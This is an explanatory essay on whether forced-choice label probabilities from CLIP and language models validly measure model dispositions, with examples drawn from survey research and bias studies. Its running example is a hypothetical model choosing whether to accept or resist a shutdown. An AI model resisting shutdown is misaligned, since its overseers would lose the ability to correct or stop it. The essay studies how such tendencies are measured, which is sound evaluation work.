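# Forced-choice label probabilities as evidence about model dispositions

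## How the probe works and what it is meant to show

In a label probability probe, a researcher gives a model a fixed list of labels or answers, called the candidate set, and records the probability the model assigns to each. The probabilities sum to one, and the model does not have to write anything that someone must then interpret. Researchers use these probes on image models to see which descriptions the models associate with which people, and on language models to study social bias, moral and political values, personality traits, and choices that matter for safety, such as whether to accept a shutdown. Most of this work uses the probabilities as a proxy for what the model tends to do. How good a proxy they are depends partly on how they are produced.

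### Captions for a face

The usual image example is OpenAI's CLIP. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and each turns its input into a vector, a long list of numbers. Training used batches of 32,768 pairs and adjusted both encoders so that the vectors of true pairs pointed in similar directions and the vectors of mismatched pairs did not. As a result, CLIP can score how well a given caption fits an image, but it cannot write a caption.

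Suppose a researcher has a photograph of a face and wants to know which occupation CLIP associates with it. She writes three captions: "A photo of a teacher", "A photo of a lawyer", "A photo of a nurse". (Whole phrases work better than bare words, because the training texts were mostly sentences. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 points of accuracy on ImageNet, a standard object recognition test, from the words "A photo of a" alone.) The image encoder produces one vector and the text encoder three. The program scales every vector to length one and computes the cosine similarity between the image and each caption, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. It then multiplies each similarity *s* by a factor *k*, which CLIP learned in training and which Radford and colleagues capped at 100, and applies the softmax function:

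$$p_i = \frac{e^{k s_i}}{\sum_j e^{k s_j}}$$

In an invented example, similarities of 0.25, 0.23 and 0.20 with a scaling factor of 100 give probabilities of 87.6, 11.8 and 0.6 percent. The difference of 0.02 between the first two similarities makes "teacher" more than seven times as probable as "lawyer". Radford and colleagues ran probes of this kind on faces, and their results depended partly on which labels they included.

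### Two answers to a question

For example, in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) gave a language model short scenarios with two possible actions each. In one scenario, the model had to choose whether to implement changes that would temporarily shut it down. We call the two answers "accept" and "resist".

A language model processes text as tokens, each about a word long or shorter. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The quick way to compare two answers is to list them in the prompt as A and B, then look up the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token. These are called first-token probabilities, and one run of the model gives both.

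The other way scores the wording of each answer. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, describe the procedure as their widely used testing program carries it out. The program appends the answer to the question and runs the model over the combined text. At each position in the answer it reads the probability of the token that stands there, given everything before it. The product of these probabilities is the sequence probability of the answer. In practice the program adds logarithms, since a product of many small numbers soon becomes too small to handle:

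$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{i} \log P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

Here *x* is the question and *y* is the answer. The researcher supplies every token, so the model generates nothing. Longer answers tend to score lower because their probability is a product of more factors below one. Biderman and colleagues list several corrections for this, the simplest of which divides the log probability by the number of tokens.

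Either way, the last step is to rescale the scores so that they sum to one over the candidate set. *JET* (Ding, 2026), which describes a system that makes decisions by this method, gives an example in which answers with probabilities of 0.06 and 0.02 become 0.75 and 0.25. The total before rescaling, here 0.08, is called the candidate mass. The remaining 0.92 is the probability of everything else the model might have written, and the rescaled figures do not show it. CLIP has no such remainder, because it computes probabilities only over a list of candidates that someone supplies.

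### From a probability to a disposition

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way across a stated range of situations. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, borrow the term from psychology, where it means the underlying tendencies that shape responses in social contexts. Writers on AI safety more often say "propensity", which *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations*, a working document from 2024, defines by quoting the auditing organisation Apollo Research, "The tendency of a system to express one behavior over another". This differs from capability, since a model may be able to write insults but hardly ever do it.

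A single label probability is a tendency in a narrow sense. If the rescaled probability of "A" is 0.75, a program that draws at random between the two letters in that proportion will pick "A" about three times in four. But this tendency is specific to one prompt. If the shutdown happens in a hospital instead of an office, or a different person asks for it, the model produces another number, which may or may not be close to the first.

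Averaging over many prompts helps, but it can hide variation between them. Suppose the average probability of "accept" across a hundred shutdown scenarios is 0.5. The probability could be near 0.5 in every scenario, or it could be near 1 in fifty and near 0 in the other fifty, depending on whether the prompt mentions a human supervisor. A model with the second pattern has a sharp disposition that depends on a condition, while a model with the first has hardly any disposition. *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations* therefore suggests weighting the scenarios by how likely they are to occur, reporting the variance between them, and, where the variance is high, looking for conditions under which it becomes low. For a sense of scale, Taubenfeld and colleagues used 2,262 scenarios to study four traits and drew 20 free-form replies to each scenario from every model, which is over 45,000 replies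 per model.

### What has to hold

In the testing of people, reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when irrelevant details change, and validity is the degree to which evidence supports the interpretation of a score. Validity is therefore a property of the interpretation, not of the test. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, illustrate the difference with a blood test for prostate-specific antigen. The test is highly reliable, and its results correlate closely with prostate cancer. Doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because the level is often high in men without cancer and because treating the cancers it finds often does not help. The same test remains useful for following patients after treatment.

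The criterion is the independent behaviour that a score should predict. For a trainee surgeon's simulator score, it would be performance on real patients. For a label probability probe, it is how the model behaves when someone uses it. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) counts predicting performance in deployment as a form of criterion validity.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, carry this way of thinking over to machine learning scores. In their scheme a measurement never implies a substantial conclusion alone; it does so only together with further assumptions. The researcher therefore has to state the conclusion, list the assumptions, collect evidence for and against each, and then cut the conclusion down to what the evidence supports. They build on the measurement theorist Michael Kane. Cook and Hatala lay out Kane's version as a chain that leads from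 an observed performance to a score, from the score to the whole domain of the test, from there to real life, and finally to a decision. A similar chain fits label probability probes. With the shutdown question as the example, it has four links:

1. *The score reflects a preference among the listed candidates.* "Accept" scores higher because of what it says, and not because it is the shorter answer, the commoner phrase or the one next to the letter A. The arithmetic of the score bears on this, and so do control prompts that score the same answers without the question.
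2. *The preference survives irrelevant changes.* This is reliability. The evidence comes from experiments that reorder the answers, paraphrase the question or change the layout, and then count how often the favourite changes.
3. *The preference extends beyond the list.* If the researcher adds "ask the supervisor first", "accept" should still beat "resist", and a model that answers the question in its own words should say something close to "accept". The evidence comes from changing the candidate set, from the candidate mass, and from comparison with written answers.
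4. *The preference predicts behaviour in open-ended use.* An agent in the middle of a task receives a shutdown notice and either complies or does not. Here the evidence is a comparison between scores and observed conduct, or a test on models whose disposition the researchers know because they trained it in.

The claims get stronger down the list, and evidence for one does not carry over to the next. A score can stay the same under every rewording and still fail to predict behaviour. If scores do predict behaviour well, the reason matters less, at least for the models and behaviours tested. *AgentHabit* (2026), a study of how AI agents go about everyday tasks, tested prediction directly with four models, and the results were not encouraging. The probe scored a written definition of each possible habit, without option letters. Its top label matched the agents' most common behaviour in 28.3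 percent of cases, compared with 45.7 percent for the same models' answers to multiple-choice questions. For one habit, the use of decorative symbols, the probe was right every time. It also scored slightly higher than the multiple-choice answers on a measure of similarity to observed behaviour (0.492 against 0.434), so the ranking of the two methods depends on which feature of behaviour is used as the criterion. An agent at work has no occasion to write out a definition of its own habits, so the probability of that definition is a rather indirect measure of what the agent will do.

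### The case for reading probabilities

Despite results like this, the method has advantages, the most obvious being that it takes little compute. Ding scored all 14,042 questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, with a 27-billion-parameter model on a single consumer graphics card in under two hours. Biderman and colleagues point out that people can express one idea in many different sentences, and that the best automatic tools for deciding whether two sentences mean the same are the very models under evaluation. A fixed list of answers avoids this problem. The method also removes sampling noise. Twenty sampled replies estimate a true probability of 0.25 with a standard error of almost 0.10, whereas a probe gives that probability directly.

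The figures are also mostly repeatable. When Ding ran another model through different graphics software on the same card, the model's top answer changed on 328 questions, or 2.3 percent.

Many commercial services do not reveal the probabilities these probes need, as Biderman and colleagues note, so the probes are mostly usable on models with open weights, or by the developers of closed ones. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes likelihood scoring as more common for models fresh from pretraining, and checking generated answers as the standard for finished assistants.

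The case for reading probabilities instead of sampling is stronger for rare behaviour, because a probability can be read even when the behaviour never appears in a sample. A behaviour too rare to show up in testing can still occur after release, when a model answers vastly more queries. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains that if a behaviour has a probability well below one in *n*, then *n* samples will almost always contain no instance of it, and they cannot be used to distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. Drawing enough samples takes a lot of computation. To establish the true frequency of seven simple behaviours, such as using a profane word, *PosteriorBench* (2026) drew 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts, a billion in all, from a very small model.

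Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that give a model its role, and recorded how probable each one made the misaligned answer to questions like the one about shutdown. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest probability that would appear among 10,000 to 90,000 others, with an average error of 0.05. This is a good forecast of a label probability, but they warn that responses to multiple-choice questions might not reflect behaviour on more open-ended prompts.

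The remaining argument is that probabilities do not depend on the model describing itself accurately. Hu and Levy (2023) make this argument in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, using an example from grammar. To find out whether a model has learned that verbs agree with their subjects, a researcher can feed it "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is". Or she can quote the same words inside a question and ask which word is most likely to come next. To answer the question, the model must have learned the rule and be able to report what it yields, so a wrong answer could come from a failure at either.

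Hu and Levy compared direct measurement with asking the model, using six models in four experiments covering word prediction, the plausibility of described events, and grammar. Direct measurement nearly always did at least as well as asking. The correlation between the two weakened as the question became less like plain next-word prediction.

Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, found much the same with three 7-billion-parameter models, each in a base version and a version tuned to follow instructions. Their hardest test used pairs such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny", where people favoured the more plausible sentence 95 percent of the time. All the models gave that sentence the higher probability in 71 to 82 percent of pairs. Asking the models directly gave less consistent results. The tuned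 version of Mistral scored 84 percent with one prompt, compared with 73 percent from probabilities, but only 50 percent, which is chance, with another. The other two models stayed at chance on every prompt. Kauf and colleagues acknowledge that word frequency and sentence length also affect the probabilities.

Both studies give less support for reading a disposition from a label probability than their titles suggest, for two reasons. First, they test knowledge, where there is a right answer to check against, and a question about values usually has none. Second, Hu and Levy suggest that a model's string probabilities correspond to its competence and its responses to prompts to its performance. If they are right, that is a problem for using string probabilities to study dispositions, which are a matter of performance. The linguist Roni Katzir, whom they cite, denies that the distinction between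 competence and performance applies to language models at all.

The other reason is how the experiments worked. When Hu and Levy asked a model to judge sentences, they compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", or of "1" and "2", instead of having it write a reply. Kauf and colleagues scored most of their prompts in the same way. The method that did badly in these studies was therefore itself a label probability probe, of the quick kind that reads the probability of an option's number or first word. The evidence favours scoring a text where the model would ordinarily produce it. The shutdown question, with its lettered answers, is closer to a self-report expressed as probabilities. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) use the better-supported method in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, where they build value profiles from the probabilities of fixed replies to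 users' everyday queries, but even they do not present the result as a measure of unconstrained behaviour.

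## What the arithmetic of the score permits

A label's probability depends on how well the label fits the input and on which other labels the researcher listed. A few lines of algebra can separate these two influences for CLIP, but whether they can be separated for a language model depends on whether the prompt contains the list.

### Odds between two labels

Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, applied CLIP's softmax formula, at the usual multiplier of 100, to photographs of 597 people. Their eight labels included "criminal", "suspicious person" and "human being". Dividing one label's probability *p* by another's removes the sum in the formula, which is the same for both, and leaves only the two cosine similarities *s*:

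$$\frac{p_i}{p_j} = e^{100(s_i - s_j)}$$

A similarity gap of 0.01 therefore gives odds of *e* to 1, or about 2.7 to 1. A gap of 0.05 gives 148 to 1.

In an invented example with three of those labels, one face has similarities of 0.230 for "criminal", 0.225 for "suspicious person" and 0.220 for "human being". The formula turns them into 51, 31 and 19 percent (the sum is 101 because of rounding). Much of the spread between these percentages comes from the multiplier. Radford and colleagues started training with a multiplier of about 14 and capped it at 100 to keep training stable. With the starting value, the same similarities would give 36, 33 and 31 percent.

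The formula also discards the overall level of the similarities. If all three were lower by 0.1, the percentages would be the same, because the common factor cancels. The percentages therefore don't show whether any label fits well. The builders of LAION-400M, a large collection of captioned web images, used CLIP to throw out captions that did not match their pictures. According to Birhane and colleagues, the similarity cut-off was 0.28 or 0.3, depending on the version of CLIP. Those cut-offs are only a rough guide for short labels, but all three labels in the example fall below them, and one still gets 51 percent.

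### Adding a label

Now suppose the researcher adds "man" to the list, with a similarity of 0.250. "Man" gets 79 percent, and "criminal" drops from 51 percent to 11 percent. Nothing about the face or the word "criminal" has changed, and the odds of "criminal" against "human being" are still 2.7 to 1. For a single image, a new label can shrink the shares of the old ones but cannot change their order.

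Comparisons between images can change with the list of labels. Suppose the list contains only "criminal" and "human being", and take two invented faces, A and B. Face A has a similarity of 0.230 to "criminal" and 0.220 to "human being", so "criminal" gets 73 percent. Face B has similarities of 0.225 and 0.220, so "criminal" gets 62 percent. On this list, CLIP associates face A more strongly with crime than face B.

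Suppose, though, that A is a man's face and B a woman's, and the researcher adds the label "man", which has a similarity of 0.250 with A and 0.220 with B. "Criminal" now gets 11 percent for A and 45 percent for B, which reverses the comparison. If all the men in a study resembled A and all the women resembled B, the study's conclusion about the two groups would also reverse. Counting top labels does not help, because "criminal" comes first for both faces on the short list but only for B on the longer one. Real label lists can produce such shifts too.

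Each list measures how "criminal" scores relative to the other labels on that list, so I would not call either list wrong. But it is misleading to report the result as the strength of CLIP's association between a group and crime without giving the other labels.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Choice theory has a name for the property that kept the odds at 2.7 to 1. A chooser satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives if the odds between two options stay the same whatever other options are available. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed this as an axiom in 1959. In his model every option *i* has a fixed positive strength *v*, and the probability of choosing it from a set *S* is its share of the total strength:

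$$P(i \mid S) = \frac{v_i}{\sum_{j \in S} v_j}$$

CLIP follows this rule exactly, with strengths of $e^{100 s_i}$. Economists call the same rule the multinomial logit model, and *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024) starts from this equivalence.

Bierlaire's *Nested logit models* presents the classic objection in the form that transport researchers use. A traveller can go by car or by bus, both take the same time, and the model gives each a probability of one half. Suppose the buses differ only in colour, half of them red and half blue. If the researcher lists the two colours as separate options, the model gives the car and each colour of bus a probability of one third. A more sensible forecast would leave the car at one half and give each colour of bus a quarter.

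CLIP has the red bus problem, meaning that an idea gets a larger combined probability when the list has more labels for it. When the only labels are "criminal" and "human being", CLIP gives "criminal" 73 percent for face A. Adding "person", which means much the same as "human being" and also scores 0.220, lowers "criminal" to 58 percent. Adding "suspicious person" at 0.225 to the original two labels instead brings the two crime labels to 81 percent together.

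A language model can satisfy independence in the same way. If the program scores each answer separately and the question does not mention the answers, the sequence probability of "accept" is fixed, and adding "ask the supervisor first" to the candidate set changes only the rescaled shares. Ding's system works this way, so Ding describes its output as relative to the supplied answers.

Once the prompt lists the options, independence is no longer guaranteed. The list is part of the model's input, so adding a third option changes the input, and the model computes every score afresh. Within one prompt, the odds between two tokens depend only on the scores of those two tokens, which is Luce's rule again. Whether the same odds hold in a second prompt with a longer list must be tested empirically. Buchanan and Foster (2026) make this distinction formally in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language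 Models*.

Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose between two investment portfolios, each with a stated expected return and standard deviation. They then added a third portfolio with a lower return and higher risk than either of the others. Their index is 1 if adding it leaves the odds between the original two unchanged. The index ranged from 0.920 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to 0.122 for Gemma 4. For a single comparison, an index of 0.920 means the odds changed by a factor of about 1.2, and 0.122 means a factor of about 15. The models' order of preference was much more consistent. Every model always favoured a portfolio with higher return and lower risk, and circular preferences were rare in most models.

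*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) compared the two ways of scoring more directly. The models classified short texts, such as customers' messages to a bank, and the paper measured the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) between the correct label and the highest-scoring incorrect label. In a small model that scores each option separately, adding one option typically moved the log-odds by 0.01 to 0.03. In a language model of similar size, with all the options in the prompt, the typical shift was 0.70 to 1.10, which multiplies or divides the odds by about two to three.

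They mainly studied Jev, a commercial model built to return a probability for each option, and its results fell between the two. Adding an off-topic option typically moved Jev's log-odds by 0.20 to 0.23, even when that option took at most 0.1 percent of the probability. This is somewhat more than the difference of 0.15 to 0.17 between identical runs. Rescaling cannot explain the shift, because it does not change the odds. The shift grew with the length of the list and reached about 1 at 255 options. Still, one extra option changed Jev's top answer on only 5 or 6 percent of the bank messages, unless it paraphrased the rival.

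The paraphrase in this experiment corresponds to the red bus, and breaking Luce's rule helped Jev here. The correct label had 65.6 percent on average before a paraphrase of its rival was added to the list. Luce's rule predicts a fall to about 49 percent, but the label fell only to 64.0 percent. So a model that violates independence is not necessarily choosing badly, and people violate it too. However, the violation does mean that probabilities from different lists are not comparable, and that no formula will convert between them.

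Sometimes the violation is visible without calculation. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) illustrates this with a survey question about how important family is in one's life. With all the options present, a model might give 84 percent to "very important" and 7 percent to "not very important". After the researcher removes "not at all important", which had received hardly any probability, the model might give them 75 and 15 percent. If the scores were fixed, removing an option could only raise the shares of the others, but here the share of "very important" falls.

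### Probability outside the list

Rescaling also hides the candidate mass, which is the total probability of the listed labels. If a language model gives "accept" a probability of 3 percent and "resist" 1 percent, the rescaled figures are 75 and 25 percent, even though 96 percent of the probability belongs to replies that the researcher did not list. Those replies may include paraphrases of "resist", requests for more information, and text unrelated to the choice.

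How much could the missing probability matter? Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, give a simple bound for the case where it consists of other wordings of the listed answers. Write *M* for the candidate mass, and $P_1$ and $P_2$ for the unscaled probabilities of the top two candidates. Other wordings cannot change the winner if

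$$1 - M < P_1 - P_2$$

In their example, someone wants to submerge themselves in water, and the choices are a whirlpool bath and a puddle. If the bath has probability 0.55 and the puddle 0.35, then 0.10 is left for all other answers. Even if all of that went to synonyms of "puddle", adding it would raise the puddle only to 0.45. In the shutdown example, 96 percent is left over and the lead is 2 points, so the bound does not rule out a change in the ranking.

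The bound assumes that no candidate is the beginning of another. If the list contains both "accept" and "accept on one condition", the sequence probability of the shorter answer includes that of the longer one, so adding them counts the longer answer's probability twice.

Candidate mass depends heavily on the format. Buchanan and Foster, who call it "completeness", found that four of their seven open-weight models put more than 99.9 percent of the probability on the letters of the listed options, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 put only 75.8 percent there. But they had already written "I choose Option" at the start of the reply, and a model can plausibly follow those words with little except a letter. A high candidate mass in such a format shows that the model follows the format, but it is weak evidence that the model would pick either option if it could answer freely. In the shutdown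 case, a model might put 99.9 percent on "A" and "B" but, without the letters, usually start its reply with a question about who ordered the shutdown.

CLIP has no candidate mass. The nearest equivalent is the raw similarity, which at least shows when every label is a poor match.

### Scores with a fixed total

Psychologists ran into the consequences of a fixed total long before language models existed. In a forced-choice questionnaire, the respondent ranks statements against one another instead of rating each one. *How IRT Can Solve Problems of Ipsative Data in Forced-Choice Questionnaires* (Brown and Maydeu-Olivares, 2012) gives an example with four statements, including "I manage to relax easily" and "I am careful over detail". The statement the respondent picks as most like them earns two points for its trait, the one they pick as least like them earns none, and the other two earn one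 each. Everyone gets four points in total, whatever they answer. Psychologists call scores with a fixed total ipsative.

Ipsative scores show which traits are stronger within one person, but not whether one person has more of a trait than another. Someone who is very relaxed and very careful can get the same scores as someone who is barely either. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares repeat an older example in which a group of scientists, who may care about beauty as much as anyone else, scores low on aesthetic interests only because its theoretical interests are so high.

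Label probabilities also have a fixed total, so the same limits apply. If one model gives "honesty" 60 percent against "kindness" and another gives it 50, the first model may be more honest, less kind, or both. Faces A and B had a similar problem, since a high share for "criminal" can come from a weak match with the other labels.

The fixed total also distorts correlations. Suppose a researcher probes many models and compares each label's probability with some criterion *Y*, such as how often the models comply with a shutdown. The probabilities sum to one for every model, and a constant does not covary with anything, so

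$$\sum_i \mathrm{Cov}(p_i, Y) = \mathrm{Cov}\Big(\sum_i p_i,\, Y\Big) = 0$$

If "honesty" covaries positively with compliance, the other labels together must covary negatively with it by the same amount, even if every trait on the list really makes compliance more likely. With two labels, the second correlation is the first with its sign reversed, so it adds no evidence. For *k* labels with equal variances, the average correlation between labels is −1/(*k* − 1), or −0.5 for three labels, whatever the real relationship between the traits.

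Brown and Maydeu-Olivares attribute the problem to the scoring rather than the questionnaire. They propose Thurstonian item response theory, which assumes that each statement has a hidden appeal that depends on the respondent's level of one trait, and that the respondent prefers the statement with the greater appeal. Fitting this model to many comparisons can recover absolute trait levels, but only if the statements are paired suitably. When both statements in a pair express a high level of their traits, a respondent who is higher on both traits finds both statements more appealing, so the difference in appeal barely changes. The difference does change when one statement expresses a high level and the other a low level, but such a pair usually has an obviously flattering answer.

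Schulte, Holling and Bürkner (2020), in *Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?*, tested the remedy by simulation. When all the statements pointed in the same direction, the estimates remained partly ipsative, even with 30 traits. They also describe a study in which the old ipsative scores had an average correlation of 0.38 with job performance, while the new scores did not correlate with it. Relative scores can evidently predict behaviour in some settings, so a fixed total does not make a probe worthless.

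*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) applies the remedy to language models, using 30 pairs of personality statements matched for social desirability. A typical label probability probe uses one list and no model of how the answers arise, so it offers no comparable way to recover absolute levels.

### What to report instead

For CLIP, and for language models that score answers separately, the log-odds between two named labels are a better summary than a percentage. They equal 100 times the difference in similarity for CLIP, and the difference in log probability for a language model. (Common words and answer length still influence them, and need corrections of their own.) For the two invented faces, the figures are these:

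| Measure | Face A | Face B |
|---|---|---|
| "Criminal", two labels on the list | 73% | 62% |
| "Criminal", with "man" added | 11% | 45% |
| Log-odds of "criminal" against "human being" | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Log-odds of "criminal" against "man" | −2.0 | 0.5 |
| Raw similarity to "criminal" | 0.230 | 0.225 |

The log-odds relative to "human being" are the same on both lists, so the reversal disappears, but it returns if the researcher uses "man" as the reference label. Log-odds remove the influence of the other labels on the list but still depend on the reference label, so the researcher should choose that label before seeing the results and explain why it suits both groups.

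Raw similarities need no reference label, and anyone who has them can compute every other row of the table. Their weakness is that one photograph may match all captions slightly better than another does, for reasons unrelated to crime. Publishing the similarities for the whole list lets readers check for this.

When the prompt lists the options, log-odds hold only for that list, so any report of them has to include the list. Rajput and colleagues also asked Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each option. This made the scores almost completely independent of the list, but taking the option with the highest "yes" score as the answer was 8.7 percentage points less accurate than asking Jev to choose. They recommend the choice format for picking an answer and separate questions for getting scores to compare.

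Rescaled probabilities from a language model should be reported with the candidate mass, preferably for each prompt, because an average can hide prompts where the mass is tiny. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that listing the answers in the prompt raises the candidate mass considerably. When the prompt also included two worked examples, other wordings of the answers could have changed the instruction-tuned models' choices in no more than 5 percent of cases. But for some models without such tuning, listing the answers made accuracy substantially worse. It also makes the odds between two answers depend on the rest of the list, so researchers who raise the candidate mass this way lose the guarantee of independence.

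## Experiments that change the list of candidates

The simplest way to test how much a result depends on the candidate set is to change the set and rerun the probe. Survey researchers have done this with people for decades. In a split-ballot experiment, they put different versions of a question to comparable samples and compare the answers. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, point out that such experiments can show that answers depend on the version, but usually not which version is better.

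### Open and closed questions

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked Americans what they would most prefer in a job, using both a closed question, which lists the possible answers, and an open question, which people answer in their own words. The closed version offered high income, no danger of being fired, short working hours, chances for advancement, and important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment. According to Kalton and Schuman, 59.1 percent chose accomplishment, and only 1 percent of the answers fell outside the list. In the open version, nearly 60 percent did. Many people mentioned pleasant work or good working conditions, which the researchers had not thought to include.

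The shares changed by very different factors between the open and closed versions. If about 40 percent of open answers fit the list, Luce's rule predicts that each share should grow by a factor of about 2.5 in the closed version, and rescaling a language model's probabilities would have the same effect. But the shares for income and job security were almost the same in both versions, while accomplishment grew by a factor of 2.8, from 21.3 percent, and advancement by a factor of almost ten, from 1.8 to 17.2 percent. Some of this may come from the coding, since the nearest open category to "accomplishment" was "stimulating work", but nobody could have worked out the closed results from the open ones.

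Because the original list may have been a bad one, Schuman and Presser wrote a new list based on the open answers and repeated the comparison twice. The new list still covered only 58 percent of the open answers, and the open and closed versions of the question still gave different results.

A better-known example is a survey about the 2008 US presidential election, described in Pew Research Center's *High Marks for the Campaign, a High Bar for Obama* (2008). Within days of the vote, interviewers asked voters which issue had mattered most to their choice. When the interviewers read out five issues, 58 percent picked the economy. In a separate sample that heard no list, 35 percent named it. Energy policy got 6 percent with the list and less than half a percent without it. People who heard the list could name something else, but Pew's *Writing Survey Questions* reports that only 8 percent did,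 whereas 43 percent of the open answers were not among the five issues.

Krosnick (1999) reports in *Survey Research* that people mostly choose from the list even when it omits their best answer. A list can also remind people of things they would not have thought of. The political science site Good Authority cites a 1986 survey that asked about the most important event or change of the previous 50 years. Only 1 percent volunteered the invention of the computer, but 30 percent chose it from a list.

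Open answers are not necessarily the true ones. The 29 percent who needed a reminder about the computer may well have meant what they said. Krosnick cites old studies in which open questions were more reliable and more valid than closed ones, while Kalton and Schuman cite indirect evidence that well-made closed questions are sometimes more valid. So a gap between open and closed answers shows that at least one set depends on the format, but deciding which to trust requires a separate criterion.

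### Do comparisons between groups survive?

Experienced survey analysts know that raw percentages depend on the question, so they trust comparisons more. Even if a list inflates the share choosing "accomplishment", the inflation might be equal for men and women, and the difference between them would then be real. Schuman and Presser called this assumption "form-resistant correlation". Studies of bias in models rely on it too, since they usually report a difference between groups of faces or names instead of a single percentage.

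The assumption often holds, but not always. Men were more likely than women to value pay and advancement in the closed version of the job question, but not in the open version. The 2008 election survey is a milder exception, since Obama's voters chose the economy more often than McCain's in both versions, but the gap was 22 points with the list (68 versus 46 percent) and 32 points without it (50 versus 18 percent).

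Comparisons over time are somewhat more reliable. In *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments*, Schuman and Scott (1988) used a question from the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, about whether men are better suited emotionally for politics than women. In 1974, 47.0 percent agreed that most men are. In another sample, where people could also choose "equally suited" or "women are better suited", 33.1 percent chose men. By 1982 these figures had fallen by 9.3 and 8.7 points respectively. Either version would have led to the same conclusion about the trend, provided that the researcher used the same one in both years.

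### Adding "don't know"

A forced choice can lead people to state opinions they don't have. Schuman and Presser asked about proposed laws that hardly anyone could have heard of, and 30 percent of people gave an opinion. When the question offered "no opinion" as an answer, 10 percent or fewer gave one. An extra option of this kind takes some share from the other answers, and it may take more from one than from another.

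Schuman and Scott measured both effects with a question about whether local courts deal too harshly or not harshly enough with criminals. One version added the option of not having enough information to say. This raised "don't know" answers from 6.8 to 29.0 percent in 1974, and from 3.8 to 14.4 percent in 1982. Among people who gave an opinion, the split between the two answers hardly changed, which is roughly what independence of irrelevant alternatives predicts. In 1974, 84 percent of them said "not harshly enough" without the extra option and 85 percent with it. In 1982, the figure was about 89 percent with either version.

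The effect of adding a middle option is less predictable. In one set of experiments that Kalton and Schuman review, an explicit neutral answer drew 10 to 20 percent more people, and took them proportionately from both sides. In another set it drew 15 to 49 percent more, and the balance between the sides changed in two of three experiments. Good Authority describes a clearer case, from two polls on who was to blame for the arrest of the Harvard professor Henry Louis Gates by a police officer named Crowley. When "both" was not on the list, 10 percent still said "both" and 25 percent blamed Crowley. When it was listed, 29 percent chose it and 11 percent blamed Crowley. If "both" had drawn proportionately from all other answers, about 20 percent would still have blamed Crowley. These were separate polls, so other differences between them may have contributed.

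Researchers still disagree about whether a questionnaire should offer "don't know". Krosnick and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, analysed nine experiments and found that the option appealed most to the least educated respondents. It was also more popular among people who put little effort into the survey, and late in the interview. Leaving it out did not make answers less consistent over time, and Krosnick and colleagues conclude that the option may hide real opinions. *Scale-Sensitive Response Behavior* describes the evidence since then as contradictory. Models don't get tired, but a high share for "don't know" is similarly ambiguous. It could mean that the model has no stable preference, or that it was trained to avoid the topic.

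### Adding "child" to CLIP's labels

In *Evaluating CLIP*, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) ran the best-known experiment of this kind on an image model. They tested whether CLIP would attach degrading labels to some groups of people more than to others, using 10,000 photographs from FairFace, a collection of faces annotated with race, gender and age. Of the 21 labels on their list, fourteen combined one of seven racial categories with a gender, three concerned crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"), and four were non-human ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan"). CLIP classified each photograph under the label with the highest score.

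CLIP put 4.9 percent of the photographs in a non-human category. It gave a crime label to 16.5 percent of the male faces and 9.8 percent of the female ones. The rates were highest for people aged 0 to 20, of whom about 18 percent got a crime label and 14 percent a non-human one. Agarwal and colleagues then added one label, "child", and repeated the test. The table gives the percentage of each age group with a crime or non-human label before and after the addition, using the full figures from Radford and colleagues' original CLIP paper.

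| Age | Original list | With "child" added |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 30.3% | 2.3% |
| 3–9 | 35.0% | 4.3% |
| 10–19 | 29.5% | 14.7% |
| 20–29 | 16.3% | 15.0% |
| 30–39 | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| 40–49 | 18.5% | 18.2% |
| 50–59 | 19.1% | 18.6% |
| 60–69 | 16.2% | 15.5% |
| Over 70 | 10.4% | 9.4% |

With the original list of labels, CLIP seems to associate small children with crime and animals far more than it does adults. When one more label is added, children under ten receive the crime and animal labels least often of any age group, and teenagers receive them less often than people in their fifties. This is the same reversal as in the earlier example of the two invented faces, but in real data, and it is a clear failure of form-resistant correlation.

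Adding a label cannot reorder the existing ones, so every photograph that dropped out of the crime and non-human categories matched "child" better than any other label on the list. The original list had no good description of a toddler. "White man", "East Asian woman" and "thief" all fit a toddler badly, but CLIP still had to rank one of the labels first.

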